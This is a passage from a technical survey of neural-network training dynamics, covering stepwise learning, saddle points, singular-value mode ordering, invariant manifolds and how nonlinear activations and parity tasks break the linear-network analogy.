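Their theory treats the vector for each context as freely adjustable, whereas a real model has to compute it from the words. This makes the model a product of two matrices. With squared error, the exact solution applies, and the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its singular value. Language models use cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the next token), which couples the modes, and nobody has proved the order in which they are learned under that loss. Earlier work had shown that training with cross-entropy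 makes the vectors approach the modes of a matrix that closely resembles the one above, provided they have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Practical language models usually have far fewer dimensions.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), it distinguished animals from plants. It learned finer classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. In this dataset, the distinction between animals and plants is both the broadest and the strongest, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned it first because of its breadth or its strength. A dataset in which a narrower distinction has the larger singular value, as size does in the example above, could separate these two explanations.

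The analysis of real text covered the structure of the modes but not when a model learns them. It used 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from short stories, and did the same with Wikipedia articles. Most individual modes had no clear meaning, but words that fell on the same side of each of the first five to seven modes formed recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, months and numbers.

### Frequencies, then pairs, then longer sequences

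*What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites evidence that language models learn the statistics of short n-grams (sequences of n tokens) before those of longer ones. The linear theory can account for this if we treat contexts as the items and next tokens as their properties. All contexts share the overall word frequencies, contexts that end in the same word share more, and contexts that end in the same two words share more still. These nested groups form a category tree, so the model should learn single-word frequencies first, then pairs, then triples. But longer sequences are also rarer, so any learner that needs a certain number of examples would show the same order.

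In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied a task where this explanation doesn't apply. Each sequence follows its own random rules, which the model has to infer from the sequence itself. The simplest strategy is to count how often each token has appeared so far. A better one is to find earlier copies of the current token and count what followed them. Matching the last two tokens is better still, and so on. When each token depended on the previous three, a transformer's loss plateaued near the loss of each strategy in turn.

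In a smaller task, where each token depended on the previous two, both heads in the first layer initially attended to all earlier tokens equally. Both then shifted to the previous token, and the loss stopped falling. When the loss fell again, one head had shifted to the token two places back.

Varre and colleagues proved that each shorter strategy is a "near-stationary point" in a simplified two-layer transformer. The gradient there approaches zero as the sequences grow longer and the attention becomes more sharply focused. This is partly because the strategy's errors cancel out among sequences that end in the same few tokens. Also, the heads that could look further back pass nothing on, and the second layer gives no weight to their output. Changing only what the heads pass on or only the weight the second layer gives it has no effect, just as changing only a or only b has no effect at a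 = b = 0.

The theorem helps explain why training stalls, but not the order of the stages. It doesn't show which direction leads away from a near-stationary point or how long the escape takes. Under certain assumptions, a strategy that matches only the token two places back is also near-stationary. In these data that token is no less important than the immediately preceding one, so the theorem doesn't explain why both heads learned to use the preceding token first.

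The later stages don't correspond to modes of an input-output correlation matrix. A linear network could compute token frequencies by averaging the tokens it has seen, but it can't check whether two tokens match. The order of the stages is evidence that models learn simple patterns before complex ones, but singular values can't explain that order here.

### Grammars learned from the bottom up

Training on artificial grammars also produces a series of plateaus. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on a grammar with four levels. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, which expands into two, then four, then eight, then 16 visible tokens. Every symbol at each level has m equally likely expansions.

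During pretraining, the loss on the last token passed through successive plateaus, which matched the lowest possible losses for a model that sees only the previous 0, 1, 3, 7 or 15 tokens. The loss dropped from one plateau to the next when the model learned another level of the grammar. The time to learn level ℓ, counted from the bottom, was consistent with scaling as m^(ℓ+1). With m = 8, each level would take eight times as long as the one below it.

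A model that learns strong correlations first would also learn the grammar from the bottom up, because neighbouring tokens have the strongest correlations. This order looks like the reverse of the one in Saxe and colleagues' category tree, where learning starts with the broadest distinction, but that tree sorts items into categories, whereas the grammar's tree describes how parts of a sequence combine.

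The timing is harder to reconcile with the linear theory. The correlation between a token and the hidden symbol above it shrinks by a factor of √m with each level. If mode strengths shrank at the same rate, the learning time, which the linear theory makes inversely proportional to strength, would grow by a factor of √m per level, or about 2.8 for m = 8 instead of 8. Luo and colleagues adopt an explanation from earlier work on the same grammar, that a correlation becomes learnable once the model has trained on enough examples to distinguish it from sampling noise. The number required grows with the inverse square of the correlation, which gives the factor of m. The grammar experiment therefore supports the predicted order but suggests that learning is limited by the amount of data seen, not by a slow escape from a saddle point.

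The time the model took to stop producing a deleted rule did scale inversely with the correlation when Luo and colleagues removed some of the grammar's rules and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. With each higher level of the grammar, this time grew by a factor equal to the square root of the number of retained expansions. They suggest that the model was adjusting how it used existing features rather than learning the hierarchy again. Their calculation is justified only for the lowest level, and it isn't yet known why it also fits the higher ones.

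### A shared order of skills

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* provides the broadest evidence from large models. It proposes the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", under which skills emerge in a stable order that is similar across models, and combined skills emerge after their components. The study tracked performance on 91 small tasks in ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, over at most the first trillion tokens of training. Of the tasks, 53 were simple, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple operations, for example to turn "write" into "WRITING".

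A task counted as learned when exact-match accuracy first passed a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81 over all 45 pairs. Models learned copying and simple coreference (working out what a word refers to) early, then changes of case, changes of word form, translation, and finally most multi-step tasks. This is compatible with the large differences between seeds described earlier, because the time when a model learns a task can vary while the order of very different tasks stays much the same.

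In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its components. In 19, they learned it before one component, and in three, before both. All three involved giving a word's first letter.

The scoring contributes to these patterns. Suppose a model performs each of two operations correctly 85% of the time, and the errors are independent. Each operation has passed the threshold, but the combination succeeds only about 72% of the time, which is below the threshold. A combined task would therefore tend to pass the threshold later even if every skill improved smoothly. Tasks that a model never learned also tie for last place in its ranking, which may raise the correlations if different models fail at the same tasks. The agreement between models fell substantially when the study defined learning relative to each model's own best score.

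None of this tests whether models learn in singular-value order, because the study didn't measure how strongly the training data supported each task. Two of its models, Amber and Crystal, learned the tasks in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, although Amber trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code. If mode strength sets the order, the relative strengths of these tasks must be similar in both mixtures, which researchers could check. If they differ, something else, such as the difficulty of the computation, must keep the order stable.

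### The singular values of the weights

Researchers can also look for modes in a model's weight matrices during training. In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for two GPT-2 and two LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They divided each matrix's singular values by their sum, which leaves only their relative sizes, and measured how much these changed from step to step.

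In the smallest model, the relative sizes changed rapidly for about 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from around 10 to around 4. After that, they changed about a hundred times less per step, even though the weights were still far from their final values. In the other models, the relative sizes also settled early, at about the time the loss began its slow decline.

This appears to contradict the linear theory. In the copying task with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1, each layer starts with three tiny singular values that grow large at three separate times, so their relative sizes keep changing until the last mode is learned. If a language model learned the same way, its spectrum should also keep changing during the long decline.

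It might not, for several reasons. With thousands of modes, a single new one would hardly alter the relative sizes. A matrix can also learn something new by rotating its singular directions while its singular values stay the same. And the measure becomes less sensitive as the weights grow, because a step of a given size then changes their proportions less. Zhang and colleagues' own theorem, for a one-layer transformer, relies on this effect to bound the change per step by a multiple of the learning rate divided by the size of the weights.

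The measurements therefore show when the proportions settle, but not which directions the model learned first. To test whether the model learns in order of singular value, researchers would have to compute the modes of a corpus's next-token statistics, as Karkada and colleagues did for word pairs, and track them in the model's predictions during training.

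## What do linear and nonlinear networks share when they stall?

Many of the plateaus described so far occurred in networks whose tasks don't split into modes, such as transformers that infer rules from their context. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) propose that these networks, like linear ones, spend each plateau computing something that a narrower network of the same design could also compute. In their account, which first appeared in December 2025, each drop in the loss then increases the width needed by one unit, or a few.

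### Neurons, kernels and heads

The framework covers any layer whose output is a sum over units:

Σ φ(x; u_i) v_i

Unit i computes φ(x; u_i) from the layer's input x and its own input weights u_i. Its output weights v_i determine what this contributes to the sum. Other layers may come before and after.

In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron. A linear neuron computes u·x, and a ReLU neuron does the same but replaces negative results with zero. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a kernel, a small set of weights that the layer applies at every position of an image or sequence. In an attention layer, a unit is a head. Its input weights are the query and key matrices, which produce the attention pattern, and its output weights are the value matrix, which determines what information the head passes on.

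The effective width of a network is the smallest number of units needed to compute its current function. This is the rank for a linear network, and it corresponds to the number of kinks, the places where the function changes slope, for a ReLU network.

### A narrow solution inside a wider network

Suppose a network with a single hidden neuron computes vφ(ux), and training has found its best weights. The gradient is zero there, so

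Σ e φ(ux) = 0 and v Σ e φ′(ux) x = 0

where e is the error on an example, φ′ is the slope of φ, and the sums run over all examples. Now add a second neuron with the same input weight u, and split the output weight between the two so that v₁ + v₂ = v. The wider network computes the same function and makes the same errors. The gradient for v₁ and for v₂ is the sum on the left, which is zero. The gradient for each input weight is the expression on the right with v₁ or v₂ in place of v, which is also zero. Gradient flow therefore stops at this point, even if two different neurons would do much better.

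Fukumizu and Amari (1999) discovered this construction in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*. In one of their examples, the best single neuron had input weight u = 0.475 and output weight v = 0.984. In the two-neuron network, the points where both input weights are 0.475 and the output weights add up to 0.984 then form a line of stationary points.

In this example, the points on the line where v₁ and v₂ are both positive are local minima, and the rest are saddle points. Fukumizu and Amari compared the point where both output weights are 0.492 with a million random settings close to it, and all of them had a higher loss. So a nonlinear network, unlike a deep linear one, can have a local minimum that is worse than its best solution.

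Fukumizu and Amari also showed how such a minimum can cause a plateau. If training updates the weights after every example, the resulting noise moves them along the line, where the loss is constant, until they reach the saddles and escape. In an experiment that started a network of three tanh neurons near a minimum of this kind, the loss stayed almost flat for about 50,000 passes through the data before it fell steeply. The proof that these local minima exist covers only networks with one output. Fukumizu and Amari conclude that every point on the line is a saddle when the network has several outputs.

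Their other construction adds a neuron whose input and output weights are all zero, which always produces a saddle. The saddle at a = b = 0 in the two-weight network is the simplest case, because there the construction adds a neuron to a network that has none.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham extended both constructions, zero units and exact duplicates, to kernels and attention heads, and added one each for ReLU and linear neurons. An extra ReLU neuron can be a scaled copy of an existing one, because multiplying its input weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. An extra linear neuron can be any weighted sum of the existing ones. In their simulations, networks stalled at saddles with zero, scaled or mixed units, but not at those that need exact duplicates. The constructions also work in several layers at once, so the solution of a narrow deep network reappears in every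 wider network of the same depth.

### Relations that training preserves

These stationary points explain why a network might stall, but not where it goes next. That depends on invariant manifolds, which gradient flow never leaves. Zhang, Saxe and Latham describe four kinds:

- Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical.
- A unit whose weights are all zero receives no gradient, so it stays at zero. (This requires a unit that outputs zero when its input weights are zero.)
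- If one ReLU neuron's weights are all twice those of another, they remain so.
- If one linear neuron's weights are a weighted sum of other neurons' weights, they remain that same weighted sum.

Each relation makes one unit redundant. A single unit with doubled output weights can replace two identical ones, and a zero unit can be removed. If units 1 and 2 of a ten-unit layer are identical, and so are units 3 and 4, the layer's effective width is at most eight.

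Suppose one of the ten units has reached the best solution available to a single unit, and the other nine are at zero. This is a saddle with effective width one. If one of the nine moves slightly away from zero in a direction that lowers the loss, the other eight stay at zero. The network then trains exactly as a two-unit network would, and it settles at a stationary point of the two-unit network. If the task needs more than two units, this point is usually another saddle of the full network, and a small push to a third unit starts the next step.

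In real training, random starting weights give all ten units a small push at once. The network can therefore follow this path only approximately, and only if one unit, or one direction in weight space, grows much faster than the rest. Zhang, Saxe and Latham identify two possible causes of this uneven growth.

### Linear units: the data set the pace

If units are linear in their input weights and the loss is the squared error, units with tiny weights don't affect one another. Each unit's input weights change at rates that depend linearly on its output weights, and vice versa. With τ = 1, the part of a unit along mode k grows as e^(s_k t), as in the earlier calculation for random starting weights.

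Let the starting weights have size ε. The part along the strongest mode reaches size 1 at time ln(1/ε)/s₁. By then, the part along the next mode has grown to about

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and strengths 4 and 2, this is 0.001, so the weights point almost entirely along the strongest mode. With strengths 4 and 3.9, it is about 0.7, and the two modes are hardly separated.

All the units grow along the same direction, so the weight matrices have a rank close to one even though every unit is active. This puts the network near an invariant manifold of effective width one, which leads it to the next saddle. There the process repeats with the remaining modes. If the two strongest modes are equally strong, they grow together and the effective width rises by two.

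### Quadratic units: a head start decides

Other units are quadratic in their input weights. One example is a neuron that squares its input, (u·x)². Another is a head in linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax function that normally makes the attention weights positive and add up to 1. The output of such a head depends on the product of its query and key weights. Near zero, the speed of each weight is then proportional to a product of two small weights instead of to a single one. The simplest equation with this property is

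dv/dt = v²

To solve it, consider 1/v. Its rate of change is −(dv/dt)/v², which equals −1, so 1/v falls steadily and

v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

Suppose one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008. Their reciprocals start at 100 and 125, and both fall by 1 per unit of time:

| Time | Unit that starts at 0.01 | Unit that starts at 0.008 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 1.5 |
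| 90 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 3.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.038 | 26 |

Under exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the ratio would stay at 1.25 forever. Quadratic growth turns a small head start into a large lead, and smaller starting weights make the lead larger. If both units started a hundred times smaller, the leading one would be about 2,500 times as large as the other when it reached 1. (The formula goes to infinity at time 100, but in a real network growth slows down as the error shrinks.)

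Zhang, Saxe and Latham derive a similar result for the full equations of a quadratic unit. When one unit's weights reach a moderate size, those of all the others are still of order ε. The network is then close to the invariant manifold on which all units but one are zero. After the network reaches the next saddle, one of the small units outgrows the others.

So the two kinds of network have different weights on a plateau. Linear networks spread the computation across their units, which gives low-rank weights, whereas quadratic networks concentrate most of it in a few units, which gives sparse weights. Both kinds of growth can also occur in one model. According to *Focus and Dilution* (2026), some matrices in an attention model approach rank one within a time proportional to log(1/ε), while the query and key matrices stay near their initial size because the linear term in their equations is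 zero at the origin.

### Six networks with the same plateau

Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained six two-layer networks on small tasks that two units could solve. In each network, the loss stalled partway at a value that a single unit could reach, then dropped to its final value. The weights during this plateau fell into three groups:

| Network | Unit | Weights during the intermediate plateau |
|---|---|---|
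| Linear, fully connected or convolutional | Neuron or kernel | All units lie along one direction |
| ReLU, fully connected or convolutional | Neuron or kernel | The large units are positive multiples of one another |
| Linear attention, or neurons that square their input | Head or neuron | One unit is large and the others are near zero |

The fully connected ReLU network had two examples to learn, with orthogonal inputs and targets of 1 and −1. A single ReLU neuron can't produce both a positive and a negative output, so the network had to fit one example, stall, and then fit the other. Neither growth calculation covers ReLU neurons, but Zhang, Saxe and Latham conjecture that they behave like linear ones, because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero.

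They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits. The loss had two plateaus and two drops. One singular value of the first-layer weights grew at each drop, while the third stayed close to zero. The second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5.

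### Telling the two causes apart

If the data separate the directions, plateaus should depend on the singular values and hardly at all on the number of units, whereas if the starting weights separate the units, plateaus should depend more on the number of units than on the singular values. Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested these predictions with linear networks and linear attention on tasks with three modes, whose strengths followed a power law.

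#### More units

Adding neurons to the linear network had little effect on its loss curve, but adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus. With more random draws, the largest starting values are closer together. The equation dv/dt = v² gives a rough estimate of the effect. With ten starting values drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ε, the two largest are typically about 1.54ε and 1.00ε, and the delay between their rises is about 0.35/ε. With a hundred, the two largest are about 2.51ε and 2.15ε, and the delay shrinks to about 0.07/ε.

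This may be one reason larger language models, which usually have more heads, acquire some abilities earlier. But this explanation doesn't fit induction heads, whose onset hardly depends on model size.

#### Equal singular values

Making the strengths more similar shortened the plateaus in both models. When all three strengths were equal, the linear network kept only its initial plateau and then learned everything in one drop. Linear attention still had intermediate plateaus, though shorter ones, because its heads started from different values. A series of plateaus and drops in an attention model's loss is therefore not evidence that its task has modes of different strengths.

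#### Different starting weights

Larger random starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus. With starting weights of intermediate size, the plateaus were less distinct, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

In a more surprising test, a linear network started from *large* low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. This starting point is far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss fell exponentially from the first step, then went through plateaus and S-shaped drops. When the starting weights already had the rank the task required, the loss fell in one rapid exponential drop, although the network ended with the low-rank weights associated with rich training. An exponential loss curve is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy training.

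### When the steps should appear

From these results, Zhang, Saxe and Latham derive two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics:

- The starting weights are close to an invariant manifold whose effective width is too small for the task.
- Training leaves each saddle along a path close to an invariant manifold with only one or a few more effective units.

Large random starting weights normally violate the requirement on the starting point. Tanh networks generally violate the requirement on the escape path, even when their weights start small. If a single unit is enough for the task, as in a linear network with one output, there are no intermediate saddles.

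Small random weights satisfy the requirement on the starting point because they are close to the setting where every unit is zero. But the test with large low-rank weights shows that small weights aren't necessary. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conjecture that the distance from the starting weights to manifolds of low effective width determines how much a network changes its internal features.

### How much of this is proved

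The theorems about stationary points and invariant manifolds hold for layers of this form in networks of any depth, and for any loss that is twice differentiable in the network's output. The analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks trained by gradient flow on squared error, and only near a saddle.

The argument linking the two is partly heuristic. Random starting weights put a network near an invariant manifold but not on it, and nobody has worked out how close it must be to reach the next saddle before drifting away. The effective width also doesn't determine which saddle comes next. For example, the copying task with modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 has three rank-one saddles, and in general the theory doesn't predict which one a network will approach. The only proof of the full path that Zhang, Saxe and Latham knew of is for diagonal linear networks, whose weight matrices are diagonal,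 in the limit of small starting weights.

For deeper networks, they conjecture that the outcome depends on whether a unit is linear or quadratic in its own weights. In a three-layer linear network, each weight in a mode grows in proportion to the product of two others, much as in linear attention. But the neurons of the second hidden layer all share the same first-layer weights and are linear in their own, so the conjecture predicts separate directions rather than separate units. Simulations agreed with this. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result, that along the best direction of escape from the origin, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, since the factor does not reach 2 until layer 16.

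Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested them in four-layer linear and ReLU networks. The loss still fell in steps, but the networks learned faster when the connection bypassed more layers. The bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned, so a four-layer network with two bypassed layers behaved much like a two-layer one. Long escape times in deep linear networks may therefore be a poor guide to transformers of the same depth.

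Researchers also don't know whether the list of stationary points is complete. If it is, any network truly stalled at a stationary point is computing something a narrower network could compute, and researchers could check this in a trained model. According to Barez and colleagues, the connection between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

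## Where do nonlinear activations break the analogy?

Near the saddle at the origin, smooth activation functions such as tanh make little difference, because a network with tiny weights is almost linear. The analogy starts to fail later in training, once the weights have grown, or earlier if the target has no linear part for the network to learn.

### The first escape survives

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a deep nonlinear network stays near the origin. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one output, trained by gradient flow on squared error. The activation σ must be smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero. This includes tanh and also GELU and SiLU, two functions common in language models. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the rest start at ordinary size. Up to a constant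 factor, the escape time is:

| Layers with small starting weights (r) | Escape time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ |
| 3 or more | 1/(Γε^(r−2)) |

Γ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input vector by its target and averaging over the data. With one output, this average is the single row of the input-output correlation matrix, up to a constant factor, so Γ corresponds to the mode strength s.

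These escape times match those of a deep linear network, except that the number of layers that start with small weights replaces the total depth. A ten-layer network with only two such layers has a logarithmic escape time, like a two-layer linear network.

The proof needs a substitute for the conserved quantity a² − b². Take one neuron that computes bσ(ax), and write z for ax. Gradient flow changes a² at a rate that contains zσ′(z), and changes b² at a rate that contains σ(z) in the same place. The difference between the two is

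zσ′(z) − σ(z)

which Rawal and DeWeese call the homogeneity defect. It is zero for a linear neuron and for a ReLU, because scaling their input by a positive number scales their output equally. For tanh it is about −2z³/3, which is −0.0007 at z = 0.1 but −0.34 at z = 1. For GELU it is about 0.4z², or 0.004 at z = 0.1. The layers therefore stay nearly balanced throughout the first escape, and the balance can fail afterwards.

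The simulations agree well with the theorem. With four small layers, the constant that the theorem does not specify varied by only about 3% as ε rose from 12% to 40% of the escape threshold, for each of tanh, GELU and SiLU. Rawal and DeWeese also computed Γ directly from two standard image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. After they fitted the constant in one setting, the formula predicted escape times for other targets and starting weights.

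The targets could contain several nonlinear features, each depending on one direction of the input. These features all began to grow together, in fixed proportions, during a single escape. Features that pull in opposing directions partly cancel in Γ, which delays the escape. Predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, compared with 38% to 49% for predictions that ignored the cancellation.

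A linear network with one output has only one mode, so it would also escape once. The joint escape therefore doesn't prove that nonlinearity eliminates stepwise learning. The theorem doesn't cover what happens after the first escape, and Rawal and DeWeese leave open whether the network then learns the nonlinear remainder of the target in steps.

### Tanh networks can miss the next saddle

At first, a two-layer tanh network trains like a linear one, and every neuron's input weight vector turns towards the strongest mode. These vectors still differ in length because each grows from its own random initial value.

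In linear and ReLU networks, one neuron can replace several whose weights are positive multiples of one another, and gradient flow preserves the proportions. Neither is true of tanh networks. For an input of 1, doubling a tanh neuron's weight from 0.5 to 1 raises its output from 0.46 to 0.76, which is less than double. Together, neurons with these two weights compute a function that no single tanh neuron can compute. Zhang, Saxe and Latham point out that nothing therefore drives the network to the saddle where one unit produces the entire output. They conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general.

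They support this with a simulation, not a theorem, so there may be exceptions. The tanh network that Saxe and colleagues trained in 2013 followed the linear formula, on a task that a linear network could solve. Tanh networks can also stall for a long time, as Fukumizu and Amari's did when training started near a minimum with duplicated neurons. But we can no longer use the modes of the data to predict where the later plateaus will be.

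A small change to the activation can restore the steps in training. When Zhang, Saxe and Latham used z·tanh(z), which is approximately z² near zero, the units grew one at a time and the network moved from saddle to saddle, as quadratic networks do.

### A task with no modes at all

The linear theory fails most clearly on a problem with only two inputs. Each input, x₁ and x₂, is either 1 or −1, and the target is their product, y = x₁x₂. This target is called two-bit parity, and it is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ.

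| x₁ | x₂ | y | y times x₁ | y times x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| | | Sum | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to zero, so the input-output correlation matrix is zero and the task has no modes. In the a-times-b problem, setting s = 0 gives τ da/dt = −ab², so the weights can only shrink. The loss of a linear network of any depth cannot fall below 2, its value when the output is zero. Γ is also zero, a case Rawal and DeWeese exclude from their theorem.

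Two neurons that square their input can solve the task exactly:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The origin is still a saddle point for such a network, but escape from it depends on a different statistic. Near the origin, the average of y(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)², which equals 2u₁u₂, drives the training of a neuron that computes v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)². The neuron therefore responds to the correlation between the target and *products* of inputs, which C_yx doesn't contain.

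The relevant statistics depend on the activation. A tanh network without bias terms can't learn this task, because reversing the sign of both inputs reverses the sign of its output but leaves x₁x₂ unchanged. Four ReLU neurons are enough to represent the product. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) shows that on this kind of data, wide two-layer networks with small initial weights converge to the same features as a four-neuron network, provided the four-neuron network's features stay aligned during training. Effective width is therefore still a useful idea here, even though singular values aren't.

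### How far the network has to leap

Theorists have replaced mode strength with measures of how well hidden a target is. One of these, the *information exponent*, applies when the inputs are Gaussian and the target depends only on z, the input's component along a single direction. It is the degree of the first polynomial that appears when the target is written as a sum of the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. A target with a linear correlation has exponent 1, which is the case Rawal and DeWeese solved, and z² − 1 has exponent 2. The function z³ also has exponent 1, because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z and so contains a linear term.

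Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to targets that depend on several inputs. If the inputs are 1 or −1, any target is a sum of products of inputs. Put the products in the order that introduces new inputs as gradually as possible. The *leap* is the largest number of new inputs that any one product then adds. For example:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one input to those before it.
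- x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has a leap of 4.

Suppose the network has d inputs, the targets depend on only these four, and each training step uses a new random example. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that the number of steps needed to learn a target grows as d^(leap − 1), or as d if the leap is 1, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, the first target would take on the order of a hundred steps and the second on the order of a million.

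The staircase target is easier to learn because the network can find x₁ from its linear correlation with the target. Once some neurons respond to x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives them a signal about x₂, and each later term does the same for the next input. With the single product, the network has to align with all four inputs at once.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a target made of four products, which contained the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 inputs. The loss fell in steps, with waits that they describe as roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴, where d is the number of inputs. They proved the saddle-to-saddle path only for a particular class of functions with Gaussian inputs, for two-layer networks whose layers train separately with modified gradient steps, and for leaps that get larger as training proceeds.

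Modes in the exact solution are learned independently, but in a staircase, removing an early product can make a later one far harder to learn. This is closer to what happened in BERT, where blocking a grammatical attention structure also blocked the ability that followed it. The leap also lets us estimate how much longer the plateau lasts when a task depends on four bits instead of three, which the model with ready-made skills does not.

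Training on parity tasks can still produce a loss curve that looks just like a deep linear network's. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) notes that Barak and colleagues saw sharp transitions on these tasks after a gradual build-up that didn't show in the loss. Modes in a linear network also grow during a plateau without showing in the loss.

Paren's own experiments suggest that the length of the wait can depend on more than correlations. A transformer did worse on parity with twice the width, twice as many steps and 30 times as many distinct examples. When the dataset was large and the number of steps was fixed, accuracy on the training data also stayed low, so the larger dataset had slowed training itself.

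### Neurons that all do the same thing

A network can also stall because its neurons have not yet specialized in different parts of the task. Rawal and DeWeese trace the discovery of these specialization plateaus to 1995 papers by Saad and Solla and by Biehl and Schwarze. Both studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher".

Suppose the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and the student network has two ReLU neurons. The best direction for a single neuron is (1, 1), halfway between the directions of the target's two neurons. If the starting weights are small, both student neurons can turn toward (1, 1) first.

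While the student's two neurons share a direction, the student can only compute a multiple of ReLU(x₁ + x₂). This approximates the target fairly well when the inputs have the same sign, but with inputs of 2 and −1, the target is 2 and the student's output is only about 1. Averaged over the inputs, the two neurons can remove at most 87% of the initial loss in this state.

To remove the remaining loss, one neuron has to turn towards x₁ and the other towards x₂. Turning them apart by a small angle lowers the loss only in proportion to the square of the angle, so they separate slowly at first and then faster. The point where the two neurons coincide is a saddle of the kind that arises when a wide network contains the solution of a narrower one.

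No mode of a linear network corresponds to this plateau. The target has one output and therefore one mode, so a linear network would stop improving after removing 38% of the loss. Specialization also wouldn't lower a linear network's loss, because any mixture of neurons that gives the right product of matrices works equally well. The last drop in the ReLU network's loss comes entirely from fitting the part of the target that no linear map can fit.

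### Each neuron sees its own dataset

The linear theory can be adapted more closely to ReLU networks, because each ReLU is either on or off for any one example, so the network acts as a linear network on that example. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to describe a ReLU network as a *gated deep linear network*, a set of linear pathways that gates switch on or off for each example.

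With gating, the correlations that drive a pathway come only from the examples on which it is active. In two-bit parity, a neuron with weights (1, 1) is active only on the input (1, 1), where the target is 1. Its own correlation vector is therefore (1, 1), which gives it a signal to learn from. The correlation vector for the full dataset is (0, 0), so a linear network would have no such signal.

Jarvis and colleagues tested this on a version of the parity task with a third input, equal to Δ when the target is 1 and −Δ when it is −1. For any Δ above zero, a linear network could solve the task from the third input alone. They compared two sets of pathways:

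- Two pathways, one active on both positive examples and the other on both negative examples. The two positive examples add up to (0, 0, 2Δ), a vector of length 2Δ.
- Four pathways, each active on a single example, whose input has length √(2 + Δ²).

With small starting weights, the pathways with the longer vector should learn faster, for the same reason that a stronger mode does. The two vectors are equally long when Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. A ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons behaved like the faster set of pathways, and switched from one set to the other at about this value. For any Δ between 0 and 0.82, it learned a nonlinear solution even though a linear one was available.

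Singular values therefore still determine the speed of learning, but only once the gates are known. This description is useful when a few gating patterns cover the whole dataset. Copying the gates neuron by neuron from the trained ReLU network is always possible, but it would explain very little. In most of the tasks that Jarvis and colleagues solved, the gates also stayed fixed from the start of training, which isn't guaranteed in real networks.

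The pathways also needn't match the divisions a person would draw. In another task, a network had to list objects' properties, some of which applied in only one of three contexts. Each context-specific pathway was active in two contexts rather than one, and produced errors that other pathways had to cancel. Jarvis and colleagues argue that this happens because sharing neurons between contexts lowers the loss fastest.

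### A replacement for singular-value order

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule, not based on mode strength, for what a nonlinear two-layer network with small starting weights learns next. A neuron is *dormant* while its weights are near zero and *active* once they are large enough to affect the output. Under this rule, training alternates between two steps.

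During a plateau, the active neurons stay put. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction that maximizes its *utility*, the average over the data of

(output of the neuron) × (remaining error of the network)

During a drop, a dormant neuron becomes active, and the active neurons together reduce the loss until they settle. The remaining error changes the utilities of the dormant neurons, and the cycle repeats. An active neuron can also become dormant again.

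The length of a plateau depends on how quickly the dormant neurons grow. If a neuron's weights have overall size ρ, and U is its utility for weights of size 1 in the same direction, then with a suitable unit of time

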